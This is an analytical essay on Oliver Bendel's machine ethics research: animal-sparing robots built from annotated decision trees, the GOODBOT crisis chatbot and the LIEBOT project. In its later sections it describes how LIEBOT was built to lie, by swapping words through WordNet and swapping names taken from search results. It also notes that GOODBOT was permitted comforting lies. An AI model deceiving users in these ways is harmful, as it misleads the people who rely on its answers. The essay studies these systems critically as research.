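# Oliver Bendel's machine ethics at the AAAI Spring Symposia

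## What is Oliver Bendel's machine ethics, and what are the AAAI Spring Symposia?

Oliver Bendel is a philosopher of technology and an information systems scholar. He has been a professor at the School of Business FHNW in Switzerland since April 2009, according to *Scientist*, the biography on his website, and since September 2026 he has also been a visiting scholar at the University of Potsdam. Much of his work is designing machines that follow a few moral rules, or that break one on purpose. These include a robot vacuum cleaner that spares insects, a chatbot that responds to users' troubles and another chatbot that lies. This field is called machine ethics. Bendel wrote about it mainly in German until March 2016, when he presented a paper at one of the Spring Symposia of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). The symposia are small research meetings that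 run in parallel for a few days each year, and they were held at Stanford University for a long time. He contributed again in 2017 and 2018.

### Machine ethics as a design discipline

Machine ethics is the study and construction of machines whose own decisions follow moral rules. In *Machine Ethics* (2011), Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson distinguish it from an older kind of ethics that addresses the people who use machines. For example, a rule against filming the neighbours with a camera drone is ethics for people because the owner has to follow it, while software that stops the drone from filming them, whoever is flying it, is machine ethics.

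Bendel accepts this contrast and adds a practical aim. In Teachtoday's interview *The moral of the machine*, he said that machine ethics "explores and produces machine morality". He uses the term "machine morality" much as other people use "artificial intelligence", to name a simulation. In his view, machines have no consciousness, will or empathy, and therefore no reason of their own to be moral, but they can follow rules very well. When he writes that a machine decides, he means that it works through its questions and arrives at one of several actions that its designers have provided. He does not think that every machine ought to have moral rules. The field explores what is possible, and for Bendel this includes immoral machines, which he builds to study the damage they could do.

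A few years earlier, he had explored the philosophical side of this in *Über gute und böse Maschinen* ("On good and evil machines", 2013), an article for the magazine *ict* that examined which classical moral theories a computer could run. Duty ethics, which judges an act by whether it obeys a rule, suits a program with ranked rules. An ethics of consequences suits a formula, and one of his students had written one for self-driving cars that weighs the possible outcomes of an accident and picks the least harmful. For virtue ethics, he suggested systems that learn exemplary traits, though he doubted that the resulting actions would always be good. The magazine's author note describes him as a representative of machine ethics who expects the discipline to suffer setbacks and thinks it should be modest.

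Bendel's tone is more impatient in *Annotated Decision Trees for Simple Moral Machines* (2016), where he calls machine ethics a "design discipline" located between artificial intelligence, robotics, computer science and philosophy. He means that the field should produce concepts and prototypes and be judged by them. He writes that the time for collecting ideas is long past, and that machine ethics must not lose time as artificial intelligence did or spend another fifty years talking. What it produces needs the backing of philosophy and technology, and must be compatible with society.

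In his papers, Bendel therefore asks a designer to pick a machine and one of its tasks, then write down the reasons for each rule that governs the task. He does not try to settle which moral theory is correct. He raises the obvious objection that this gives philosophy too little attention, since modellers may work in a hands-on spirit with a layman's understanding of ethics. He answers that feasibility is a merit because it reduces some of the fear of moral machines, and that a designer can discuss ethical theories in an accompanying document. This reply is rather weak. His procedure requires the short moral notes on the rules but not the accompanying document, so a designer could complete every step without encountering a moral theory.

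*Oliver Bendel Joins the University of Potsdam as Visiting Scholar*, a 2026 notice on his website, gives a better defence. It calls the method "constructive-experimental" and describes construction as a way of finding things out. Bendel first builds a prototype to learn whether a given moral rule can be implemented technically. He then examines the result for limits, contradictions and unexpected consequences, and takes these back to his original ethical question. On this account, even a machine that behaves badly counts as a finding, because it can inform that question. The 2016 paper calls for results but says much less about what one might learn from them.

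### Simple and complex moral machines

Bendel limits this ambition by distinguishing simple moral machines from complex ones. In the 2016 paper, he defines a simple moral machine as a partly or fully autonomous system that follows a few simple rules in the standard situations for which it was developed. The definition also includes machines that reach correct decisions by observing and by analysing stored cases, but his worked examples rely on rules. A complex moral machine has to master a large number of morally charged situations.

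The photo drone is an example of a simple moral machine. Companies, media, scientists and police forces use private drones, and most people object when one photographs them secretly. Bendel proposes adding image and pattern recognition so that the drone refrains from taking such pictures but otherwise stays fully functional. He also imagines a drone for photographing plants and animals that would not photograph humans at all. Because drones can also frighten animals, it would adjust to them by choosing among a few options: take no photograph, photograph from a great height, or photograph from various heights.

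Wind turbines are another example, since birds and bats frequently collide with them. A turbine could use ultrasonic systems and image recognition to detect an approaching animal and shut down, and turbines could alert one another to the movements of a flock. Sensors farther out could set off sounds and lights as an early warning. Bendel reports that a few animal-friendly prototypes were already in operation in 2016. His list also includes a chatbot that gives a helpline number when a user mentions suicide, and a 3D printer that analyses a file and will not print a pistol.

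The complex cases include self-driving cars in accidents with people and military drones with orders to kill particular people. A car whose brakes fail might have to choose between hitting a man or a woman, an old person or a young one, an individual or a group. Bendel thinks a choice between the well-being of different people will almost always be a moral dilemma. His 2013 article gives the example of an armed drone that must kill every terrorist but, as a higher priority, must not kill any civilian. The drone finds its target in the middle of a crowd and turns away, as it should. A week later, the same man arranges for an aeroplane to be flown into a nuclear power station. Both rules worked as intended and their order of priority was defensible, but few people would be comfortable with the result.

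Bendel offers the two terms "for orientation" and does not draw a sharp line between them, because a car can fall under either. A car that brakes for any person, and otherwise adjusts its braking to the kind of animal in the road, does not have to compare human lives or weigh thousands of alternatives. Restricting the task far enough turns a complex machine into a simple one, where "simple" describes what is left for the machine to do. The restriction is itself a moral choice, which the designer makes before the machine runs.

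Bendel begins with animals partly because situations involving them are easier to survey. In the 2016 paper, he argues that critics hold machines to an odd standard. Discussions of moral machines keep returning to complex cases, and people forget that humans tend to fail in these too, even with high moral competence, rationality and empathy. Bendel expects few people to object if a machine gives priority to certain species, as long as this saves lives or protects a species. He does not claim that everyone feels the same about animals, and he concedes that many people would sooner run over a giant tarantula than a newborn kitten. But a designer can work with such disagreement, and a design discipline needs to show working machines.

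That argument is tactical, and it would no longer hold if the technology became good enough for the hard cases. Bendel also has a moral argument, which he made more plainly in the press. *Menschenleben sind keine Rechengrösse* ("Human lives are not a quantity to calculate with"), an FHNW blog post by Sarah Straumann (2016), quotes an interview with him that the *Stuttgarter Zeitung* printed nine days before the Stanford meeting opened. In the interview he says that he does not oppose autonomous cars as such, but thinks the car is unsuitable for applied machine ethics where human lives are at stake, and that he works on avoiding collisions with animals instead. He told Teachtoday that a car should brake automatically for a person in the road but should not count potential victims or judge them by age, sex and health. Better sensors would not meet this objection, which also fits poorly with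 the accident formula his student had devised. When he described that formula in 2013, the only doubt he expressed was whether the people affected could follow its reasoning.

### The AAAI Spring Symposia

The 2016 paper offers a procedure and a worked model but no finished car. This fits the Spring Symposia, for which AAAI (2018) invites speculative work and work in progress as well as completed research. AAAI describes the series as an annual set of meetings that run in parallel at a common site, usually on the American west coast during the spring break. The meetings allow more time for discussion than a one-day workshop, and their topics change every year. AAAI's list of past meetings goes back to 1992.

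AAAI symposia usually have 40 to 75 participants, according to the announcement of the 2024 series, and AAAI expected each participant to attend only one. A speaker therefore addresses a few dozen people, most of whom have come for the same subject, though the published papers can reach a wider audience.

Machine ethics had been discussed in English for more than ten years when Bendel's first paper at the association appeared. The association held a Fall Symposium on Machine Ethics in 2005, which brought computer scientists and philosophers together to clarify what the new field was and how one might build an ethical machine. The AAAI contents list has nineteen contributions besides the preface, including one on a robot that would act on utilitarian principles, one on deontological machine ethics and a critical comparison of machine ethics with human ethics. The Andersons' 2011 volume grew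 out of this symposium, and Bendel cites the volume in the opening lines of his paper.

Bendel's first symposium was "Ethical and Moral Considerations in Non-Human Agents", one of seven AAAI symposia held at Stanford from 21 to 23 March 2016 (Amato, Amir and colleagues, 2017, *Reports of the AAAI 2016 Spring Symposium Series*). Bipin Indurkhya of the Jagiellonian University and Georgi Stojanov of the American University of Paris chaired it. In their call for papers on AAAI's site, the organisers invited AI researchers, legal practitioners, philosophers and neurocognitive scientists, and listed the design of moral regulations for autonomous systems as one of the topics. Ron Arkin of the Georgia Institute of Technology was one of the keynote speakers.

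AAAI's *Ethical and Moral Considerations in Non-Human Agents* contains fourteen papers. Joanna Bryson of the University of Bath, who also sat on the organising committee, contributed one on "patiency", the standing of a being to whom others can owe moral consideration. Peter Asaro of The New School in New York wrote on liability for autonomous artificial agents, and Benjamin Kuipers on morality and ethics for robots. Several papers by Luís Moniz Pereira and his colleagues dealt with cooperation, guilt and apology in populations of agents. The collection therefore went beyond machine ethics in the Andersons' sense to include how people should treat machines and who is liable when a machine does harm.

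At the 2017 symposium, "Artificial Intelligence for the Social Good", Bendel presented LADYBIRD, a vacuum cleaner that spares insects. AAAI's *Artificial Intelligence for the Social Good* also lists papers on city planning, dementia care and opinions about climate change. The 2018 symposium, "AI and Society: Ethics, Safety and Trustworthiness in Intelligent Agents", returned to ethics. The bibliography service dblp lists two papers by Bendel in *AAAI Spring Symposia 2018*, one on his series of chatbots and one on physiognomy, the old practice of reading character from faces. Francesca Rossi, Nicholas Mattei and Judy Goldsmith also contributed that year, as did Rafal Rzepka and Kenji Araki, who had already written for the Fall Symposium in 2005.

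Stanford, the symposia's former home, could not host them in 2023 because of a staff shortage, according to *Continuation of the AAAI Spring Symposia* on Bendel's website. The series returned to the campus in 2024 before moving to Burlingame, near San Francisco's airport. The latest meeting was also in Burlingame, in April, and its seven symposia included one on machine consciousness (AAAI, 2026).

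### What came over from German

Bendel had published on machine ethics in English before he did so at Stanford. He presented *Towards Machine Ethics* (2013) at a technology assessment conference in Prague, and in December that year the journal *AI & Society* published his article on the relationship between animal and machine ethics. FHNW announced the article as one of the first contributions to connect the two fields (*Zur Verbindung von Tier- und Maschinenethik*, 2013). Neither of Bendel's 2013 pieces is in the reference list of the 2016 paper.

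Most of the thirty entries in that list are German. Twelve are Bendel's own earlier works, all with German titles except a 2014 article, "Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Animals". The text never refers to two of his German pieces, one about robots in dilemmas and the other about whom the robot car brakes for. FHNW's *Für wen bremst das Roboterauto?* (2014) recommended the second to its readers. The argument draws on the other ten. Of the eighteen entries by other people, eleven are also German.

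Of the twelve works, four come from journals, two from a German business encyclopedia, one from conference proceedings, and five from trade magazines and online media. The idea of the simple moral machine goes back to one of these last five, a German-language article titled "Ich bremse auch für Tiere" ("I brake for animals too"), written for the Swiss site *inside-it.ch* in December 2013.

Most of the substance of Bendel's Stanford paper comes from his earlier paper *Einfache moralische Maschinen* ("Simple moral machines") (Bendel, 2015). This ten-page paper appeared in the peer-reviewed proceedings of a conference in Lucerne, hosted from 6 to 9 September 2015 by the AKWI, a working group for information systems at German-speaking universities of applied sciences (AKWI, *Angewandte Forschung in der Wirtschaftsinformatik*, 2015, title page). In the Stanford paper, six months later, Bendel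 refers to it more than a dozen times. He credits it for the procedure, the vacuum cleaner and drone examples, and the practice of keeping moral reasons apart from economic and safety reasons. He also cites it in the caption of the Stanford paper's central diagram, which shows the animal-friendly car.

The wording also reflects the text's German origins. Bendel writes that machine ethics analyses the "chances and limits" of moral machines, where "chances" evidently comes from the German *Chancen*, meaning opportunities. A year later, the abstract of *LADYBIRD* (2017) uses "possibilities and limits" instead, a literal translation of the heading above his 2013 German magazine article.

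## How do annotated decision trees make a machine spare animals?

Bendel's procedure, carried over from his German work, turns a moral rule into a decision tree of yes/no questions. Each answer leads the machine to another question or to an action. Economists and computer scientists use such trees widely, and Bendel adds annotations beside the questions to give the reasons for asking them. The method is easy to follow on paper, but when his students turned it into robots, most of the difficulty lay in recognising the animal.

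### Building a tree

The designer first defines the system. Bendel asks whether the machine is simple, at least in part, and whether it can make decisions with moral implications. A self-sufficient probe on Mars or in a volcano crater rarely faces a conflict, while a vehicle in city traffic often does. The designer then picks one task, because each tree covers only one, and sets its targets by deciding whether the machine should protect people or animals and whether it should only save lives or also prevent injuries.

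Next, the designer lists the possible actions, which will be the endpoints of the tree. An endpoint can also be a range, such as different strengths of braking. The designer writes the opening question only after listing the actions. For a robot vacuum cleaner, Bendel suggests "Is there anything on my track?" If the answer is no, the robot carries on cleaning, so the rest of the tree deals only with exceptions.

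The annotations come next, and Bendel suggests numbering their moral, economic and safety reasons separately. He calls the work dialectical because a question can require an assumption, and an assumption can show that a question is missing. For the photo drone, the note beside the question about plants might be that drones hardly affect plants and may approach them freely. Bendel adds that newer research has found signs of communication and perception in plants. Because the assumption is written down, a critic of the drone would know which one to challenge.

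The designer must include moral annotations and adds economic and safety notes where they are useful. Bendel states this in a list of components without arguing for it there. The reason is presumably that "stop for small objects" is the same instruction whether it protects a beetle or the motor, and a developer can tell which only from the note. In the LADYBIRD paper a year later, Bendel writes that the moral machine results "in a certain sense" from making such considerations explicit. However, he sets no standard for what the note has to contain, so even "spiders are disgusting" would meet the requirement.

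Finally, the designer adds further questions and branches. Bendel thinks that 10 to 20 questions are manageable and still fit on a screen. The sensors also limit which questions the designer can use, since each needs an unambiguous answer that the machine can check. The designer then tests the whole tree for consistency, looking for loops that repeat the same questions endlessly and dead ends that leave the machine with no action to take.

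### The car and the 40-metre check

Bendel's worked example is a car that may have to brake. It checks its lane for objects less than 40 metres away. Bendel concedes that a formula should replace this figure, because 40 metres may be too short at high speed and too long at low speed. Braking distance grows with the square of the speed. A car braking hard on a dry road, slowing by 8 metres per second every second, needs about 12 metres to stop from 50 km/h but about 48 metres from 100 km/h. At 100 km/h, it would therefore hit a deer it noticed 40 metres away.

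If the object is a person, the car makes an emergency stop regardless of who the person is. If it is an animal, the response depends on the species. Bendel's explanation has no separate rule for deer, which come under the "bigger animals" that the car should avoid hitting. Rare species receive special consideration, but Bendel does not say what the car does differently for them. The car does not brake for insects or molluscs. If the object is not alive, the car brakes for a large one to protect itself and its passengers. A small object such as a nail could also do considerable damage, but Bendel leaves such cases out to keep the model manageable.

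Bendel exempts insects because braking for them would be uneconomical and would defeat the purpose of driving. In the warmer months, the car might brake constantly or never move at all. This reasoning does not imply that an insect's life has no value. Bendel sees that a question about insects would lead to an intolerable answer, so he sets the priority in advance. He leaves open whether moral reasons should outrank economic ones in general. The tree can therefore show a compromise once the designer has reached it, but the method does not help the designer reach it. Bendel's explanation also does not settle how the car should treat a rare snail, which falls under both the rule for rare species and the exemption for molluscs.

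The car was never built, and Bendel calls it "purely conceptual" in a later review, *Passive, Active, and Proactive Systems and Machines for the Protection and Preservation* (2022). He had presented it to Daimler and Audi, among others, and got the impression that carmakers regard dead small animals as collateral damage. He also notes that the law in some countries may forbid braking for small animals, and he would activate the system only when there is hardly any traffic. The review adds an action that the 2016 explanation does not mention, in which the car could pass over a medium-sized animal, keeping it between the wheels. A Mercedes S-Class can already raise its body by 8 centimetres before a side impact, and Bendel suggests using this feature for animals. This might save a hedgehog without any braking, so leaving an action out of the decision tree can do as much harm as leaving out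 a question.

### LADYBIRD

A vacuum cleaner can treat insects better than a car can, because a short stop has almost no drawbacks. In LADYBIRD's decision tree, the robot checks whether something lies in its path, then whether it is an animal, and then how big it is. A cat is too large for the nozzle to need protection from it, but a ladybird would fit, so the robot stops. Other considerations apply if the object is not alive, and Bendel points out that a robot that can identify what it is about to suck up could also save jewellery and money.

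Bendel chose ladybirds because they crawl slowly, tend not to fly off, eat pests such as aphids and are popular with people. In *Das LADYBIRD-Projekt* (2019), a handbook chapter, however, he recalls a woman at an event who described them as little monsters invading the world. He replies that most species are useful or harmless, and that the project is about the principle anyway.

To recognise a ladybird, the robot would combine several methods. Colour sensors would pick out red or yellowish objects, pattern recognition would measure the dots on the wings and the distances between them, and image recognition would identify the whole animal. Bendel explains why the robot needs all three with the example of a piece of pizza, which can also be red and have dots but which the robot should normally remove. A robot that looked only for red would leave the pizza on the floor, and one that also looked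 for dots might do the same. If the robot instead mistook a ladybird for pizza, it would kill the insect, even though it was following the same moral rule.

Bendel published a design study in 2014, with a drawing of the robot and its planned functions, and he published the annotated tree in 2015. His university advertised a student project in January 2017, so the paper for the Stanford symposium that spring describes a design, a tree and a plan to build a prototype. According to the handbook chapter, three students of business information systems then carried out the project. They used prefabricated modules, adapted the tree and wrote the rules in Java.

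The prototype was much simpler than the design. According to Bendel's 2022 review, the students gave it only a colour sensor because they lacked time and experience with pattern and image recognition. It recognises an abstract model of a ladybird, stops in front of it and sounds an alarm, which the team made a woman's scream "for reasons unknown". With colour alone, it could not tell a ladybird from the pizza. Bendel calls it a primitive robot that could at least illustrate the idea. It shows that a program can use a sensor reading to apply a rule that makes the robot stop.

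### HAPPY HEDGEHOG

Bendel estimates that robot lawnmowers kill thousands of hedgehogs every year, most of them young. This is more serious than the problem of ladybirds on living-room floors, which he later admitted was not pressing. Between June 2019 and January 2020, four students at his university built HAPPY HEDGEHOG, a prototype mower that stops for hedgehogs. Bendel, Graf and Bollier (2021) presented it in *The Happy Hedgehog project* at the AAAI Spring Symposium "Machine Learning for Mobile Robot Navigation in the Wild", held from 22 to 24 March 2021.

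The students had wanted to add sensors to a commercial mower. *Happy Hedgehog* (Beugger, Chang and colleagues, 2020) reports that they could not get access to the code of existing models, so they imitated a mower with a PiCar, a small programmable model car. The car has a thermal camera and a lamp that helps at night. When the camera detects a warm object, the car pauses and points a second camera at it, and an image-recognition program checks whether the object is a hedgehog. If it is, the car stops for a longer time.

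The team trained the program on more than 300 pictures of hedgehogs, and in the laboratory it recognised them "with ease", according to Bendel's review. The review gives no error rate and describes no trial in a garden, where it notes that a hedgehog may be facing the other way, the grass may be tall and dense, and the lens may be dirty. These are ordinary conditions for a lawnmower, so the laboratory result is weak evidence of how many hedgehogs the machine would save.

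The students who built HAPPY HEDGEHOG drew on LADYBIRD but did not use an annotated decision tree, the method Bendel had developed for such machines. They had little need for one, because the machine protects one species with one response, and its moral rule fits into a single sentence. Nearly all the work goes into the cameras and the training pictures. A tree is more useful when a machine has to treat several kinds of animal differently, as the car does.

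Changing a mower's construction may be a simpler way to protect hedgehogs. *Wildlife Conservation at a Garden Level*, a post on Bendel's blog Robophilosophy, quotes a 2021 study by Sophie Lund Rasmussen and colleagues, who tested 18 robot mowers on dead hedgehogs. None of the mowers detected the bodies without touching them. Some caused extensive damage, but others consistently caused none, without identifying a hedgehog or making anything Bendel would call a moral decision. The test does not show how a live hedgehog would fare, but it suggests that designers should look at the mower's construction before teaching it to recognise animals.

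### Objections to the trees

Bendel himself raises several objections, including the worry that designers may have only a layman's grasp of ethics and the complaint that his trees reduce morality to measurement. A machine can determine an animal's size, species and rarity, but morality at its best also includes instinct and empathy. He replies that designers should not ignore people's feelings, but that measurement can direct attention to ugly, rare or ecologically important animals when people would otherwise protect only the pretty and trusting ones.

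This is a good reply, but LADYBIRD's design is inconsistent with it. Bendel chose the ladybird partly because it is popular, and he would allow a version that leaves spiders, woodlice and flies unprotected because some owners want to get rid of them. He acknowledges that this contradicts the animal-friendly approach. In 2022 he notes that spiders, too, are useful predators. The tree makes the prejudice visible, which has some value, but does not correct it.

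His other objections are technical, and in 2016 he leaves them largely unanswered. Measurements may be uncertain, the surroundings may be difficult, and people may deceive the machine with optical tricks. The part of the program that runs the robot may also conflict with the part that contains the moral rules. Bendel calls for better sensors and an architecture that prevents such conflicts. He also mentions Bayesian networks, which work with probabilities, as an alternative to trees.

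Uncertainty is a deeper problem for the method than this suggests. Suppose a mower's software estimates the probability that the object ahead is a hedgehog, and the designer considers killing one 99 times as bad as stopping for nothing. The mower should then stop whenever the probability is above 1 per cent. If the designer considers it only three times as bad, the threshold rises to 25 per cent. The threshold is therefore a moral decision, but a tree of yes/no questions leaves it to the recognition software, where Bendel's method does not require anyone to justify it. HAPPY HEDGEHOG deals with this rather sensibly by pausing for anything warm, which causes little delay, and making the longer stop only after a closer look.

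In *Towards animal-friendly machines* (2018), Bendel is more cautious about the trees than before, granting that they are "not without problems and contradictions", but he also makes the bolder claim that they guarantee well-founded and secure actions that the machine can repeat. Repeatability is a strength of the trees, since the same inputs always lead to the same action. The rest of the claim is too strong, because security depends on the sensors, and Bendel had written a year earlier that the moral assumptions on which the LADYBIRD tree was founded did not need to be particularly sound.

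A designer can also let a computer choose the tree's questions. *A New Architecture for Making Moral Agents Based on C4.5 Decision Tree Algorithm* (Azad-Manjiri, 2014) describes a program that advises health care workers on ethical dilemmas. The program starts from Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's principles of biomedical ethics, such as avoiding harm and respecting a patient's autonomy, and learns from demonstrations how they relate to whether an action is moral. C4.5 is a standard algorithm that builds a tree from examples by repeatedly choosing the question that best separates them. Azad-Manjiri reports that the program learns ethics well.

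This approach suits cases in which experts can judge what is right but struggle to state the rule. The tree then depends on the examples, including any bad judgements among them. People can inspect the questions in a learned tree as easily as those in Bendel's, but the algorithm chose them because they sorted the examples, without anyone needing a moral reason for them. Trained on ladybirds and breadcrumbs, it might well choose colour as the best question. Bendel's method at least requires a person to write down why a question is there, which seems better for a vacuum cleaner with a handful of rules.

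### Whose morality should a household robot follow?

In the LADYBIRD paper, Bendel answers critics who think moral machines must fail because they would need an ethics that everyone accepts. He argues that in many situations "in the household and in the garden" only the individual morality of the residents and owners matters. The robot does what its owner would do, and people who want an animal-friendly one can buy it, just as they buy fair-trade or organic products. In the handbook chapter, he also suggests a menu that lets users adjust the vacuum cleaner's morality, or a "kill button" for particular animals.

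This works as a reply to the critics. Two households that disagree about spiders can each own a robot that suits them, so a designer does not have to wait for everyone to agree. The robot also gives its owner no new permission to kill a spider, since the owner could already have vacuumed it up by hand.

But the argument covers only the people who choose the machine, even though the animal bears the harm. Singer and Tse (2022), in *AI ethics: the case for including animals*, hold that a being's interests count if it can feel pain and pleasure, whatever its owner or anyone else thinks of it. They place much of the responsibility on developers, who should foresee how their systems might hurt animals. Since an injured animal cannot complain, they want the systems to record such harm and report it outside the company, for example to regulators and animal protection organisations. They also reject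 the excuse that people have always run over animals. They argue that once a self-driving car can avoid many of these deaths with little burden on humans, its makers have a duty to use that ability.

How far this applies in the home depends on whether insects can suffer. Singer and Tse consider the evidence less conclusive for most invertebrates than for vertebrates, though they find the possibility hard to rule out. Bendel's position is therefore easiest to defend for the vacuum cleaner, the machine he devised it for.

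The argument is much weaker for robot mowers. A hedgehog is a vertebrate, and usually a wild animal that belongs to nobody. Rasmussen and colleagues think it likely that many hedgehogs will meet several robot mowers during their lives, so one careful owner cannot protect a hedgehog that also crosses the lawns of careless neighbours. The comparison with organic food doesn't support the argument either, because farms that produce ordinary meat must also obey animal protection laws. A minimum standard for mowers would have to bind every manufacturer, though owners could still choose how much further their robots should go.

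## Why build a chatbot that lies, and what did it lead to?

LIEBOT, Bendel's lying chatbot, began with a rule against lying that he had written for GOODBOT, a chatbot for people in distress that three of his students built in 2013 and early 2014. He reversed the rule in 2016 to show that someone could build a dialogue system to spread falsehoods, and to learn how designers might keep other systems truthful. Chatbots suited his kind of machine ethics because they receive the user's words as text, so the students did not have to struggle with sensors, though the program still has to work out what the words mean.

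### GOODBOT and its meta rules

In 2012 a student typed sentences such as "I want to kill myself" into various chatbots on Bendel's behalf. Most responded inappropriately, according to Robophilosophy's *A Look Back at GOODBOT*. Bendel writes in his chapter *Chatbots als Artefakte der Maschinenethik* ("Chatbots as artefacts of machine ethics") that some replied that the subject did not interest them, while others kept to the topics their makers had programmed them for. He imagined a young person with psychological problems reading such an answer.

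GOODBOT first asks for the user's name, age, gender, place of residence, situation and interests. Bendel explains in *The GOODBOT Project* (2016), an article for the German publisher Heise, that a user's age and work situation can already count as warning signs. The chatbot then mostly listens and scores what the user types. If the total suggests a risk, the chatbot escalates through three levels. On the first two, it asks further questions and tries to calm or console the user. On the third, it offers to open the website of an emergency hotline, which it selects by the user's IP address because this roughly indicates where the computer is. Other chatbots also gave out hotline numbers, but a user might get one for the wrong country if it wasn't matched to their location.

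The scoring depends on emotive words that the designers expected users to type. If someone expressed despair in other words, the chatbot might continue the ordinary conversation. Bendel concedes that such a chatbot needs extensive testing before anyone uses it where errors could have serious consequences. In 2013 he discussed whether it should be able to call the police automatically. He later judged this risky, and hard to implement now that millions of people use chatbots.

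Before the project started, Bendel published seven "meta rules" for the designers. GOODBOT should make clear that it is a machine, take the user's problems seriously, avoid hurting the user, and not lie, or at least make clear when it does. It should not moralise, should not be a snitch or evaluate what the user tells it, and should bring the user back to reality after some time.

The students amended two of these rules while building the chatbot. Rule 4, against lying, can conflict with rule 3, against hurting the user. The students gave priority to rule 3, so GOODBOT may lie if the truth would hurt the user. Bendel later gave the example of a user who asks whether he is ugly. GOODBOT should never say yes, though Bendel notes that it had no camera and so could not have known the answer.

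Rule 6, against snitching, had a more basic fault: it forbade the chatbot to evaluate what users said, which GOODBOT must do to notice a crisis. The students therefore allowed it to evaluate conversations to improve its own statements and questions, and Bendel includes the choice of a local hotline in this exception. A designer could justify collecting almost any personal detail in the same way.

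### How LIEBOT makes a true answer false

Kevin Schwegler, a business informatics student, built LIEBOT in 2016 for his bachelor's thesis. Bendel calls it a Munchausen machine, his term for a language system that systematically produces untruths. Bendel, Schwegler and Bradley Richards, also of FHNW, explain how it works in "The LIEBOT Project", a short paper in Jagiellonian University's *Machine Ethics and Machine Law* (2016), the proceedings of a conference in Cracow.

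LIEBOT would talk about anything, but it specialised in energy drinks and in Basel as a tourist destination, with ready-made lies and half-truths on both. For other questions, it looked up an answer and altered it with a certain probability, so it did not lie every time. Schwegler's thesis describes ten strategies. The simplest negates a statement, and others change the tense, leave something out or manipulate the question. The finished chatbot used seven strategies, according to slides by Bendel (2017).

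Suppose a true sentence contains the word "car". LIEBOT looks the word up in WordNet, a Princeton University database that arranges English words from the general to the specific. It moves up one level to "motor vehicle" and another to "self-propelled vehicle". It then picks a different branch at random, such as "locomotive", moves down a level to "electric locomotive", and replaces "car" with that term. An earlier version went up only one level, but the new word was often too similar to the original, such as "truck" for "car".

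This substitution does not always produce a lie. For example, "A car has wheels" would become "An electric locomotive has wheels", which is also true. Bendel, Schwegler and Richards accept this and describe some of the strategies as more like experiments, which may or may not produce an untruth.

LIEBOT could also find a replacement through a search engine. If a user asked in the summer of 2016 who the president of the United States was, LIEBOT sent the question to Yahoo, which returned "Barack Obama". It then searched for that name, took "Donald Trump" from the "People also search for" section of the results page, and answered that Donald Trump was the president. Trump won the election that November and took office in January 2017, so the answer was true by the time Bendel took the project to Stanford in March. A fixed list of lies would have gone out of date, but this method would have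 looked up the new president and replaced him with somebody else.

Bendel, Schwegler and Richards call such results "genuine machine lies" and think that they go beyond an imitation of human lying. The routes are certainly unlike a human liar's, but neither includes a step for considering what the listener will believe, as people usually do when they lie. Few users in the summer of 2016 would have believed that Trump was already president. LIEBOT's animated avatar also reveals its untruths, because the avatar's nose grows like Pinocchio's. The project therefore shows how a machine can produce falsehoods, but provides little evidence about whether it could deceive anyone with them.

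One reason the three give for building LIEBOT is that having more moral agents is in itself good for machine ethics, but that would justify building almost any moral agent. Their concern about automatically generated text is a better reason. Programs were writing or compiling more and more of what people read online, and an operator could distort that text out of self-interest, or an attacker could take over the system. Someone who has built a lying machine may be better at detecting one.

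Bendel has written on Robophilosophy that he keeps his immoral machines in his laboratory, but LIEBOT had a public website. The chatbot stopped working properly when some of the systems it relied on disappeared. The project had no budget, and Bendel (2020) reports in *Das LIEBOT-Projekt* that the chatbot could be kept only in defunct form, on an Amazon server.

### Towards a truthful machine

Bendel presented the results at the 2017 Spring Symposia in "Towards Kant Machines". FHNW's entry for the paper lists Bendel and Richards as authors, while Bendel's bibliography in the 2020 handbook entry adds Schwegler. The longer list is more likely to be right, since Schwegler had built the chatbot and co-wrote the Cracow paper.

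The title suggests the opposite of a Munchausen machine. Immanuel Kant held that one must not lie even to a murderer who asks where a friend is hiding. A strictly Kantian chatbot could stay silent but could not console a distressed user with a lie, so it would have to reject the students' amendment to GOODBOT's rule.

The practical advice in the Cracow paper is less demanding. Developers should use reliable sources and protect their knowledge bases from attack. These are sensible precautions against errors and intruders, but they don't help against an operator who wants the machine to lie, one of the dangers that LIEBOT illustrates. Schwegler's thesis also discusses how users can recognise a machine that lies systematically.

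### Can a machine lie?

Raúl Rojas, an expert on AI, argued in a 2013 essay that robots cannot lie. The Cracow paper quotes his conclusion, "Robots do not know the truth, hence they cannot lie." Bendel, Schwegler and Richards respond by asking what else to call it when a machine intentionally distorts the truth. Their question assumes that a machine can have intentions, which is part of the dispute.

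Bendel gives a better answer in *Manipulated Chatbots as Munchausen Machines*, a later Robophilosophy paper. He grants that one might deny that LIEBOT has intentions of its own, but replies that its makers programmed the intent into it, so in a way it lies on their behalf. Schwegler supplied only the general aim of saying something false, and the program found the particular falsehood that Trump was president. This weakens the objection that the makers are the liars and the chatbot is only their tool, like a forged letter.

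Rojas's point about knowledge remains. Instead of knowing the truth, LIEBOT retrieves an answer and treats it as correct. If the search engine is wrong, LIEBOT may change a false answer into a true one. A misinformed human liar could also say something true by accident, so this does not settle the matter, but the human at least has a belief to conceal.

Black (2024) applies a stricter standard for lying in *Can AI Lie?*. Drawing on the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan, Black argues that chatbots cannot lie as humans do, because the capacity to lie is evidence of a person's unconscious. Human lies also hold social life together, as when people ask about a colleague's weekend without caring about the answer. LIEBOT has no unconscious and no social life, so by this standard it produces falsehoods without lying. The distinction hardly matters to a user who wants to know what is in an energy drink.

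Bendel hesitates to count the errors of large language models (LLMs), known as hallucinations, as the work of a Munchausen machine in the strict sense, because there is no intent, or at least hardly any way to prove it. LIEBOT retrieves an answer and then replaces part of it, whereas an LLM uses what it has learned from large amounts of text to generate a likely continuation, which can be false without any such replacement.

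He considers LLM chatbots that somebody has manipulated closer to LIEBOT, and asserts that ChatGPT and similar systems pursue a political agenda, but he offers no evidence for this in the post. Even if these systems had an ideological tendency, that would not meet his own test, because it could come from the training text without anyone intending it.

Making a helpful machine mislead people can take very little work. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) showed this in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, through separate experiments with two small humanoid robots. One robot stood in for a person choosing between two buttons, one that brought a reward and one that brought a penalty. The other robot, an assistant, knew which was which. About once a second, it predicted the outcome of five possible actions: doing nothing, walking to either button, or pointing at either button.

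The assistant robot scored each outcome by how far the person would end up from the wrong button. The score was about 0.08 at the button and approached 1 farther away. The person's score is written *q*ₕ, and the robot's own score, calculated the same way, is *q*ₑ. The ethical version chose the action with the highest *q*ₕ, so it pointed to the right button when the person headed for the wrong one.

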